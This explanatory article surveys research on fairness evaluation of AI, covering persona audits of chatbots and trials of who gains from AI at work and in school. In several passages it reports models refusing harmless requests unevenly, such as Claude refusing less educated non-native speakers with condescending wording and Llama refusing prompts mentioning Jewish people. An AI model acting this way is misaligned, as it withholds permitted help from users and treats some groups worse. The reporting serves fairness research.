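For income, features such as occupation, education and working hours explained more of the gaps between groups, and adding race or ethnicity improved the model's predictions only slightly. This pattern is closer to covariate shift. For insurance, the recorded features generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with similar recorded features had different chances of being insured depending on their group. An evaluator who adjusted for features in both tasks and blamed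 the model for any remaining gap would probably have misjudged the insurance model, because some of that gap reflects information missing from the features.

The income model's risk scores were also less reliable for a combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race or ethnicity as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the original model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had only 8,910 members.

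Both tasks have a yes-or-no answer that someone recorded. Conversations with a chatbot often have no single correct answer, so the paper's exact guarantees don't apply there. Differences in the mix of requests can still create a gap in any average score, and biased ratings can hide one.

### What should an evaluator report?

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary breakdown, with control variables chosen by people who understand how the data arose. The raw and adjusted gaps are most informative together:

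| Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The groups have different cases, and improving the hard ones may narrow the gap |
| No | Yes | A favourable mix is hiding worse results on similar cases |
| Yes | Yes | The mix doesn't explain everything, so the model, the labels or unrecorded differences need checking |
| No | No | No visible problem, unless the labels are biased or people are missing |

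Some companies already report both. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how Anterior tests software that helps decide whether an insurer should approve a treatment. Anterior calculates each group's error rate with and without an adjustment for the medical guidelines involved, because some guidelines lead to more errors than others. If there are too few cases to detect a meaningful gap, the company calls the result inconclusive instead of treating it as evidence of equality.

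The evaluator also has to state the assumptions behind the adjustment. Jones and Glocker argue that every measure of bias depends on assumptions about what caused the data and which causes are fair, and that the same data can fit opposing assumptions. In the example with easy and hard cases, the evaluator could report that accuracy was 84% for one group and 72% for the other, or 78% for both with the same mix of cases, assuming that the labels were equally reliable in both groups, nobody relevant was missing, and "hard" meant the same thing for everyone. If experts disagree about one of these assumptions, the evaluator can publish the adjusted gap under each view.

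## Do AI systems answer some users worse than others?

Real users ask different questions, so a gap between two groups' results may come from the questions. A persona audit removes that explanation. The auditor asks an AI system the same questions several times and changes only the description of the person asking. The gap between descriptions $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left[R(q,a) - R(q,b)\right]$$

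where $R(q,a)$ is the quality of the answer to question $q$ under description $a$, and $n$ is the number of questions.

Comparing one answer given to each of two users proves little, because chatbots also vary their answers at random. If a system answers a question correctly 80% of the time no matter who asks, then 32% of the time one of two independent answers will be right and the other wrong. Auditors therefore need many questions, repeated answers or both.

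Personas also represent real users imperfectly. People seldom state their level of education before asking about chemistry, and descriptions written by researchers or language models can be caricatures. Real people in two groups may word their requests differently or ask about different things. A persona audit deliberately holds wording and topic constant, so it can't detect harm that results from those differences. It also covers only the answers, not what people do with them.

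### Short biographies before exam questions

Several later audits build on *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, and the biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. Each model also answered the questions without a biography, as a control.

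On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users wasn't significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, a user's country made essentially no difference to GPT-4's and Llama 3's accuracy, but Claude was less accurate for Iranians.

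Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% for the control. The other two models refused these users slightly less often than the control. When Claude refused less educated users, the researchers judged its language condescending, patronising or mocking 44% of the time. In one case, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. Claude often answered the same questions correctly for other people.

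Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their user biographies, most of them written by a language model, may exaggerate the effect. Users rarely describe village life and then ask an exam question, and the models may have been reacting partly to that unusual combination. The figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date.

### Do newer models do the same?

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of factual questions, after removing any question that might have a subjective answer. The personas differed in expertise, reading level and readiness to believe things. For example, a question about where a scientist studied medicine might come from a medical historian or from a young student who likes learning about famous doctors. The researchers report that such details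 could still affect whether the answer was correct. Most of the personas came from the models under test, so they too may be caricatures.

Users can also reveal their identity without stating it. The 2025 paper *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* tested this with Llama 3 and Qwen3, and reports that both models often answered Black users differently from white users, and women differently from men. In some applications, their answers differed on more than half of the questions. A different answer isn't always a worse one, though, and the applications included advice as well as factual information.

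How a user signals identity can reverse the result. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two small models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but refusals fell almost to zero when the request was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English instead. Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the reference text, but more negative in tone on sensitive topics. The study used only one short, very informal instruction for each dialect, so the models may have responded to the casual tone as much as to the dialect. In the shopping tasks that Seshadri and colleagues ran with real people, an AI agent succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

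The most recent of these audits, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), found more reassuring results in five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stating an identity changed the pronouns and length of the answers but did not weaken their safety warnings.

None of these is a close replication. Each changed the questions, the descriptions and the models at once, so they can't show whether the gap that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found has closed.

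### Names in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the name alone affects the answers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had six of the company's models answer the first messages of real chats, changing the user's name between answers. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. The researchers used only first messages because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A language model compared the answers, so the study could cover millions of chats while people read little of the private messages.

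The researchers found no significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race. They also looked for pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype. One prompt was a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education to a woman and engineering to a man could count as a stereotype, but it could also happen by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs. If 3% of pairs followed the stereotype and 2.5% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%.

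Across a random sample of English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large, so that stage seems to remove much of the bias.

These are good results for OpenAI, which was testing its own product. Outsiders can't reproduce them exactly because the chats are private, but the company published how its models receive names and other user information so others could run similar tests. The model that compared the answers agreed closely with human raters about gender stereotypes but less closely about racial ones. A first name is also weak evidence about a person, and Eloundou and colleagues point out that swapping names can't detect bias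 related to how different groups write or what they write about.

### Advice for people the model has to imagine

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, gave GPT-4o much more information about each user. The dataset contains 31,734 answers to the same request for financial advice from fictional Indians, who vary in gender, age, education, employment, caste and location. The model estimated each person's wealth, income and savings, gave advice, and then estimated the same amounts after the advice.

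| Wealth, income and savings combined, in thousands of rupees | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 8% |
| Mean after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20% |

The medians are much closer than the means, so a minority of very high estimates must account for most of the 60.1%. About four fifths of the gap in means after the advice already existed before it. The advice added an average of 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women, but women gained more relative to where they started (59% compared with 46%).

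In a second set of profiles, which named the person's district, men's initial lead was only 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has no information about place. That could be right, but the profiles without a district ranged in age from 18 to 70, with an especially large gender gap at 70, while those with a district were all the same age, apparently 25. Leaving out older people could therefore explain much of the drop.

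Adding caste did not reduce the gender gap. After the advice, people from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups, had on average about 113,000 rupees less than people in the "General" category. The model's estimates for people with no stated caste were close to those for the General category, so the model seems to have treated a relatively advantaged person as the default.

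The advice itself also differed. In a language model's comparison of matched answers, women more often got suggestions about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, while men got more about investing and starting a business. A human reviewer agreed with 97% of 200 randomly chosen judgements by the model. However, a simple keyword count showed little difference in topics.

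GPT-4o had to guess these people's finances because the profiles didn't include them. Its guess that men have more money than women may be accurate on average in India, and Mahajan notes that the estimates broadly follow national surveys. But the guess would be wrong for many women, and a woman with substantial savings could get advice meant for someone with almost none. The audit can't show whether stating her savings would solve the problem. It tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model several generations behind OpenAI's current ones.

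### What a gender label misses

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They kept the prompts from 952 of them and sent these to GPT-5.2 as part of a simulation of people's financial lives.

To separate the effect of a gender label from the effect of what men and women write, they took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

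$$Y = \beta_D \times \text{female author} + \beta_S \times \text{female label} + \delta + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the recommended change in the share of wealth held in diversified stock funds, $\delta$ adjusts for age, income and employment, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for a female author and −0.54 for a female label. Compared with a man's prompt labelled as a man's, the recommendation therefore changed as follows:

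| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 points |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

A persona audit with a fixed prompt would have found only the −0.54, about a third of the total. The other two thirds came from what people wrote. That part isn't necessarily unfair, because women mentioned debt and safe investments more often and may have wanted more cautious advice. The effect of the label is harder to justify, since the prompts were otherwise identical.

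No individual woman could notice an effect this small. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about twelve times the effect of the label. But a consistent bias still shifts the average over many answers, because the random variation tends to cancel out.

If people followed the AI's advice every year, those using prompts written by women would have about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 than those using prompts written by men. People who had never used AI for financial guidance would end up with $100,000 less than those who had, mainly because their prompts led to advice to save less. An audit that varied only gender and race would miss this larger gap. Racial labels had no detectable effect on the advice.

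These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone followed the advice. When they repeated the main simulation with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the advice was similar overall.

### Who gets refused?

Refusals are a kind of bad answer that is easy to count. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and toxic prompts that mention particular groups. It varied the group mentioned in the prompt, not the user sending it, but the two are related because people often ask about their own religion, ethnicity or disability.

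Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% across all groups in the same test. An earlier version, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who said they were proud of being Jewish. The models seem to have reacted to the name of a group regardless of what the prompt said about it.

Some groups appear in more toxic prompts than others, so the researchers also reweighted the overall refusal rates as if every group had the same mix of harmless and toxic prompts. This changed some groups' rates by up to 1.16 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model.

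Models can also fail in the opposite way, by going along with a toxic prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. The highest rate was for Airavata, an Indian model, which produced harmful content for 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities. Rates were far lower in better-known models, with a maximum of 0.20% for any group in Llama 3.1 8B. Two language models rated every answer. Their ratings correlated almost perfectly on how often each tested model refused (0.99) but much less on how often it produced harmful content (0.36), so the finding about disability is less certain than the one about refusals.

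A model can be safe without refusing harmless requests. In an audit using borderline prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and produced harmful content for 0.30% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both measures, with rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. The audit covered only English prompts and no proprietary models.

### Does fluent English get better answers?

Many people use chatbots in a second language, often because they want help writing in it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help from public chat collections and had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation), each on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The researchers then gave 5,000 of the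 resulting 190,911 prompts to 34 open-weight models.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. This matters to someone who wants a chatbot to make up for their weak English in a job application.

Each one-point improvement in a quality of the prompt was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's overall score out of 5. By comparison, making a model ten times larger raised the score by only about 0.21 points. If the relationship holds over the whole range, a prompt three points lower on the most influential quality would lower the answer's score by about 0.42 points, as much as using a model a hundred times smaller.

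Part of this gap has little to do with English. Content and mechanics had the strongest effects, and "content" measures how well a prompt develops its ideas. A native speaker who writes a vague request also gives the model less information. When the researchers compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

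No language learners wrote these prompts, and learners with other first languages make different mistakes. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of two human raters (0.55). The experiment also ended each exchange after one answer. Users can ask for corrections, but that would still take extra time and effort that fluent speakers avoid.

### Where the audits agree

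In all of these audits, the answers changed with something about the user or the wording, even if only the pronouns changed. The effect seems to grow with how much information the model has about the user. A first name alone made no significant difference to quality, a full biography made older models less accurate, and what people wrote about their finances affected the advice more than a gender label did. The studies used different models and measures, so this pattern needs a direct test.

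Refusals also depend heavily on the model. One of three models accounted for the extra refusals in 2024, and refusal rates still differ widely among open-weight models. Developers can therefore probably avoid much of the problem. The audits' findings on race are less consistent. Names and labels that signalled race had no detectable effect on the quality of ChatGPT's answers or on GPT-5.2's financial advice, but a stated racial identity increased refusals in two small open-weight models.

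### The same answer can suit one person and endanger another

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to lose weight, and it tells both to skip breakfast. For most people this is harmless, but someone who takes insulin could suffer a dangerous fall in blood sugar. A persona audit that checks whether everyone gets the same answer would miss this risk.

An answer is worse if it is less accurate or complete than the answer other people get to the same question, and the user's needs don't explain the difference. An ill-suited answer could be good for someone else but doesn't fit this user's circumstances.

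| | Both users get the same answer | They get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the same for both | No problem, if it is correct | One user gets a worse answer, unless only the style differs |
| The right answer depends on the user | It is ill-suited to at least one of them | It could be good advice or a stereotype |

Akpinar and colleagues argue that a system may adapt its wording to the user but should keep the facts the same. This works well for questions such as where a scientist studied, but in medical and financial advice, the relevant facts include facts about the user. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes removing demographic details that aren't critical to the question before a model works out the content of its answer. Someone then has to decide which details are critical, since a user's age doesn't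 affect what the capital of Peru is but may affect the right dose of a drug. A system that removes too much will give fewer answers that are worse because of who the user is, but more that don't suit the user's circumstances.

An evaluator needs to know who asked a question to detect an ill-suited answer. In context-aware evaluation, the evaluator has that knowledge, while in context-blind evaluation, the evaluator judges the answer for a generic user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) compared the two using answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details. People with professional experience in the two fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic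 illness and nobody to turn to.

OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without the user's profile and then with it:

| User's vulnerability | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The pattern was the same for all three models, but an average could easily hide it. If 60% of people asking about finance had low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, and the advice they got scored an average of 5.5, 5 and 3 respectively, the overall mean would be 5.1. That is slightly higher than the context-blind score, even though one user in ten would be getting somewhat unsafe advice.

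A language model gave the scores behind the drop from 5 to 3, and the researchers did not check them against expert judgements. The model may give a lower score after reading a list of someone's problems, regardless of the answer. To test this, doctors and financial advisers could write answers for the same vulnerable people, and researchers could see whether the model rates those answers as safe. Kempermann and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size. They used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability within a topic.

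Real users often mention some of their circumstances, which might solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They tried two orders, starting with either the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those regular chatbot users said they were most likely to mention. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the context-blind score. The order made no significant difference, because the two groups largely chose the same facts. On average, their top fives shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

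Each profile had 14 facts, and even the fullest prompts included only five. A chatbot could ask for the others before giving advice, but the experiments covered only a single question and answer.

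## Who gains and who loses when people work and learn with AI?

Persona audits compare answers, but people can ignore a good answer or act on a bad one. To find out who is better off, researchers have to give people access to an AI system and measure what happens to their work, income or exam results.

### How a trial compares groups

Nobody can observe the same person with and without AI at the same moment, so a trial can't measure one person's gain. It can estimate the average gain. If researchers decide at random who gets access, the people with and without it should differ only by chance, and the average effect is the difference between their average results:

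$$\text{average effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{access}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no access}}$$

An average effect of zero could mean that AI made no difference to anyone, or that some people gained as much as others lost. To test whether the effect differs between two groups, researchers add an interaction term:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 H + \beta_3 (T \times H) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is a person's result, $T$ is 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else, $H$ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The effect of access is $\beta_1$ in the group where $H$ is 0 and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ in the group where $H$ is 1. The interaction $\beta_3$ is the difference between the two effects.

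An experiment in Argentina makes a good example. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to reply to an email from a fictional boss. They had to study several sources of information, work out what was going wrong in a business and propose a solution. Some of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed at least half of a university or vocational degree with people who had completed less. The table gives average scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, with less educated people who had no AI as the zero point:

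| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | +0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.41 |

The more and less educated groups both did much better with AI, but the less educated group gained more, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them (interaction −0.41). Scores with AI still varied a good deal, so the gap didn't shrink just because everyone reached the maximum.

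The difference between two groups' effects (the interaction) needs its own significance test. Suppose AI raises one group's score by 5 points and another's by 3, each with a standard error of 2. The first effect is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which chance could easily produce.

Researchers should also choose the groups before they see any results, because trying enough ways of dividing the participants will produce a false alarm. They must sort people using information from before the trial. If they sorted business owners by their profits at the end, the low-profit group would include owners whose profits were low because they had followed bad advice.

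### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed both rules in a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés.

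Otis and colleagues gave 322 owners free access on WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five low-cost, practical suggestions. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which they seem to have largely ignored. But 36% of all the owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week. The trial therefore compares this adviser with whatever help the owners already had, which for many included AI.

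The outcome was an index of revenue and profit, which owners reported in four surveys over about two months. The researchers registered their plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first survey. The plan was to compare owners above the median for earlier performance with those below it, men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with everyone else.

The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, appeared in the journal *Management Science*. The p-values below come from its appendix, and the last column corrects them for multiple tests:

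| | Effect of access | p-value | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detectable | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | Under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| High performers | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between low and high | Over 0.20 SD | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The harm to low performers is better established than the benefit to high performers. In the 2024 version, the 95% confidence interval was −0.15 to −0.03 SD for low performers and −0.02 to 0.38 SD for high performers, so high performers' true gain could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. The effect did not differ detectably by gender or prior ChatGPT use.

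Low and high performers asked for similar help and got similar advice. On average, owners with the adviser sent it 17 messages and received about 24 suggestions. The researchers trained a model to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or high performer. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and 48% when it used the adviser's answers instead.

The owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 41% of low performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among low performers with it. High performers showed no such increase and tended to describe changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

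Discounts can easily lower profits. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes 10 and must sell twice as many to earn the same profit. But the analysis of what owners wrote was exploratory, so discounting is a plausible explanation of the harm, not an established one. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to make good use of AI advice, and that human coaches may help those who lack it.

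An interaction doesn't always mean that some people would be better off without AI. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, measure the benefit of tailoring as

$$\psi = \text{best result when people get different treatments} - \text{best result when everyone gets the same one}$$

In the 2024 estimates from Kenya, access to the AI adviser changed results by −0.09 SD for low performers and +0.19 SD for high performers. Giving everyone the adviser would raise the average by 0.05 SD, while giving it only to high performers would raise it by 0.095 SD. The difference, $\psi$, is 0.045 SD. In Argentina, $\psi$ is zero even though the interaction was larger, because both groups did better with AI. Li and Brunskill warn that a tailored policy can do worse than a uniform one in practice, because learning what suits each group takes far more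 data than finding the best single option.

### Assistants for customer-service agents

Customer-service agents have much less freedom than business owners in how they use a suggestion. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied the rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 support agents. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained roughly 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of AI in software and medicine, notes that the most experienced agents' quality occasionally fell and that the same agent gained more on rare problems than on common ones. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who already had them.

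Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomised trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, for four weeks in early 2024. Of 5,940 agents, 2,895 got an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. The researchers sorted them into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial:

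| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second | −10.4% | No significant change | +0.19 |
| Middle | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | No significant change | −0.28 |

Middle-ranked agents improved most in how quickly they identified the problem, while the weakest agents shortened their chats the most. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change on average, probably because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems. Among customers of the top fifth of agents, it rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents began switching to other chats more often and kept their customers waiting.

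These are effects of having access to the assistant, and agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of using it, the researchers in essence divide the effect of access by the usage rate. For the weakest agents, who used it in 39% of chats, this gives a rise of about 2.1 points. Using it in every chat would have raised their average rating from 2.2 to about 4.3, above the best agents' 4.0 before the trial.

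That seems too good to be true, and some of it may be regression to the mean. When researchers sort agents by one month's ratings, some land in the lowest fifth through bad luck and some in the highest through good luck. Both groups' ratings would probably move towards the middle the next month even without AI. Comparing agents who have the assistant with agents from the same fifth who don't should correct for this. But the ratings of top agents with the assistant fell by only 0.16 points between the two months, so an effect of −0.28 would imply that the ratings of top agents without it rose by about 0.12. That is possible, since ratings were rising slightly overall, but regression to the mean would tend to lower them. The results on speed are more reliable, because the researchers did not use speed to sort the agents.

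### Experienced programmers

METR's 2025 trial randomised tasks instead of people, so differences in ability between people do not affect the comparison. It found a 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues report that the programmers had expected to save 24% of their time. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, which Lobentanzer describes, found the opposite. Freelance programmers who used it built a small web server 56% faster, and the less experienced ones benefited more. Everyone in that trial did the same self-contained task, whereas the programmers in METR's trial worked on large projects they knew well. They had knowledge of those projects that the AI lacked, and they had to check its code against the projects' standards.

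METR's estimates from late 2025 suggest a speedup from AI, but they are hard to interpret. For programmers returning from the first trial, the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and for new recruits from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the main problem is that people no longer want to work without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

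Suppose AI saves 70% of the time on a fifth of tasks and 10% on the rest. If all tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 22%. But if programmers submit only the tasks where AI saves less, a trial would find 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people, and arrives at a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, so 20% is closer to a plausible upper estimate than a best guess.

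The missing participants also make it hard to say who gains. In METR's survey of technical workers, people who used AI more reported larger gains. They might use it more because it helps them more, get better with practice, or be more optimistic about it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been in the first trial.

### Tutors

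A tutor is supposed to help students do well later without it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classes within each school and year group to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led these lessons, and students worked in pairs.

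Students in the classes with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher on average, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488, because the researchers randomised 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual students.

Students who were better at maths to begin with gained more. Here the interaction uses each student's earlier score instead of two groups. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a student started above or below average, the estimated effect is roughly

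$$\text{effect} = 0.258 + 0.195z$$

On the fitted straight line, a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. The line reaches zero gain at 1.3 SD below average, and about 9% of students would start lower than that if scores followed a bell curve. The line describes the overall trend and may fit the weakest students poorly, so it doesn't show that those students lost anything.

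Google has an interest in the result, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test, and complete data exist for 1,423. Google and Fab AI write that new educational technology often widens gaps between students. They suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills held weaker students back.

AI can also leave students worse off. Lobentanzer cites a trial in which university students who studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who studied without it. Cruces and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used AI in place of their own effort did worse once they had to work without it.

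Other evidence suggests that AI can help university students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 students preparing for an exam. Students who could use the tutor whenever they liked did better than those who had to read the textbook on their own first.

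How a course uses an AI tutor seems to matter a great deal. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with maths practice. Results on a delayed test were most encouraging when students also had to get several answers right in a row, although these gains were only marginally significant. The researchers conclude that a tutor's value depends on a structure that makes students learn from their mistakes.

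The choice of test also matters. The trial at 19 universities mostly used supervised exams on paper, where students couldn't get help from AI. Final grades can include homework, which AI can do for students. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites a study of a large US public university where the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points. The study's author attributes the rise to AI doing students' unsupervised work.

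### Why do the results point in different directions?

Part of the answer is probably how much the task leaves to the user. Otis and colleagues point out that earlier trials gave people narrow tasks, where AI's suggestions were mostly good or mostly bad. The Kenyan owners got a mixture and had to choose. If a good suggestion is worth $g$, a bad one costs $h$, and a user picks a good one with probability $q$, the expected gain is

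$$qg - (1-q)h$$

Suppose $g$ and $h$ are both 10. An owner who picks well 75% of the time gains 5 on average, and one who picks well 40% of the time loses 2. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 10 and their judgement wouldn't matter.

| Trial | What the user still had to do |
|---|---|
| Argentina | Choose and edit text for one email |
| Taobao | Decide whether to send a suggestion |
| Kenya | Choose among many ideas and carry them out |
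| METR, 2025 | Check code against the standards of a large project |
| Sierra Leone | Learn the maths |

Weaker users gained most in Argentina and, on several measures, at Taobao, where AI did much of the work, while stronger users gained most in Kenya and Sierra Leone, where more depended on the user's own contribution. Even in Argentina, the chat logs showed that more educated people used the assistant somewhat better, for example by giving it more detail, which helps explain why a small gap remained.

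People's baselines also differ. Someone who already does a task well has less room to improve, which fits the small gains for experienced support agents and the slowdown for METR's programmers. Similarly, when doctors use AI to write up their notes, the time savings are concentrated among those who were slow at it before, according to Lobentanzer. But a low baseline isn't enough to make AI helpful, because low performers in Kenya had the most room to improve and did worse.

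The choice of outcome can change the conclusion within a single experiment. After the email task in Argentina, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher on these questions than those who hadn't, compared with a 1.24 SD difference on the task itself. They still scored 0.20 SD lower than more educated people who had used it. An employer who cares about the email would see most of the education gap disappear, while one who wants staff to understand the problem would see a much smaller benefit. The questions came immediately after the task, so they don't measure what people would remember a month later.

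These trials can't distinguish between the explanations because they differ in country, task, model and outcome. Results conflict even among studies of programming. Cruces and colleagues cite field experiments with 4,867 developers in which the less experienced gained more, and data on more than 160,000 developers in which the benefits went mainly to the experienced. A better test would give the same people the same assistant for both a narrow task and an open-ended one, and check whether which group gains more depends on the task.

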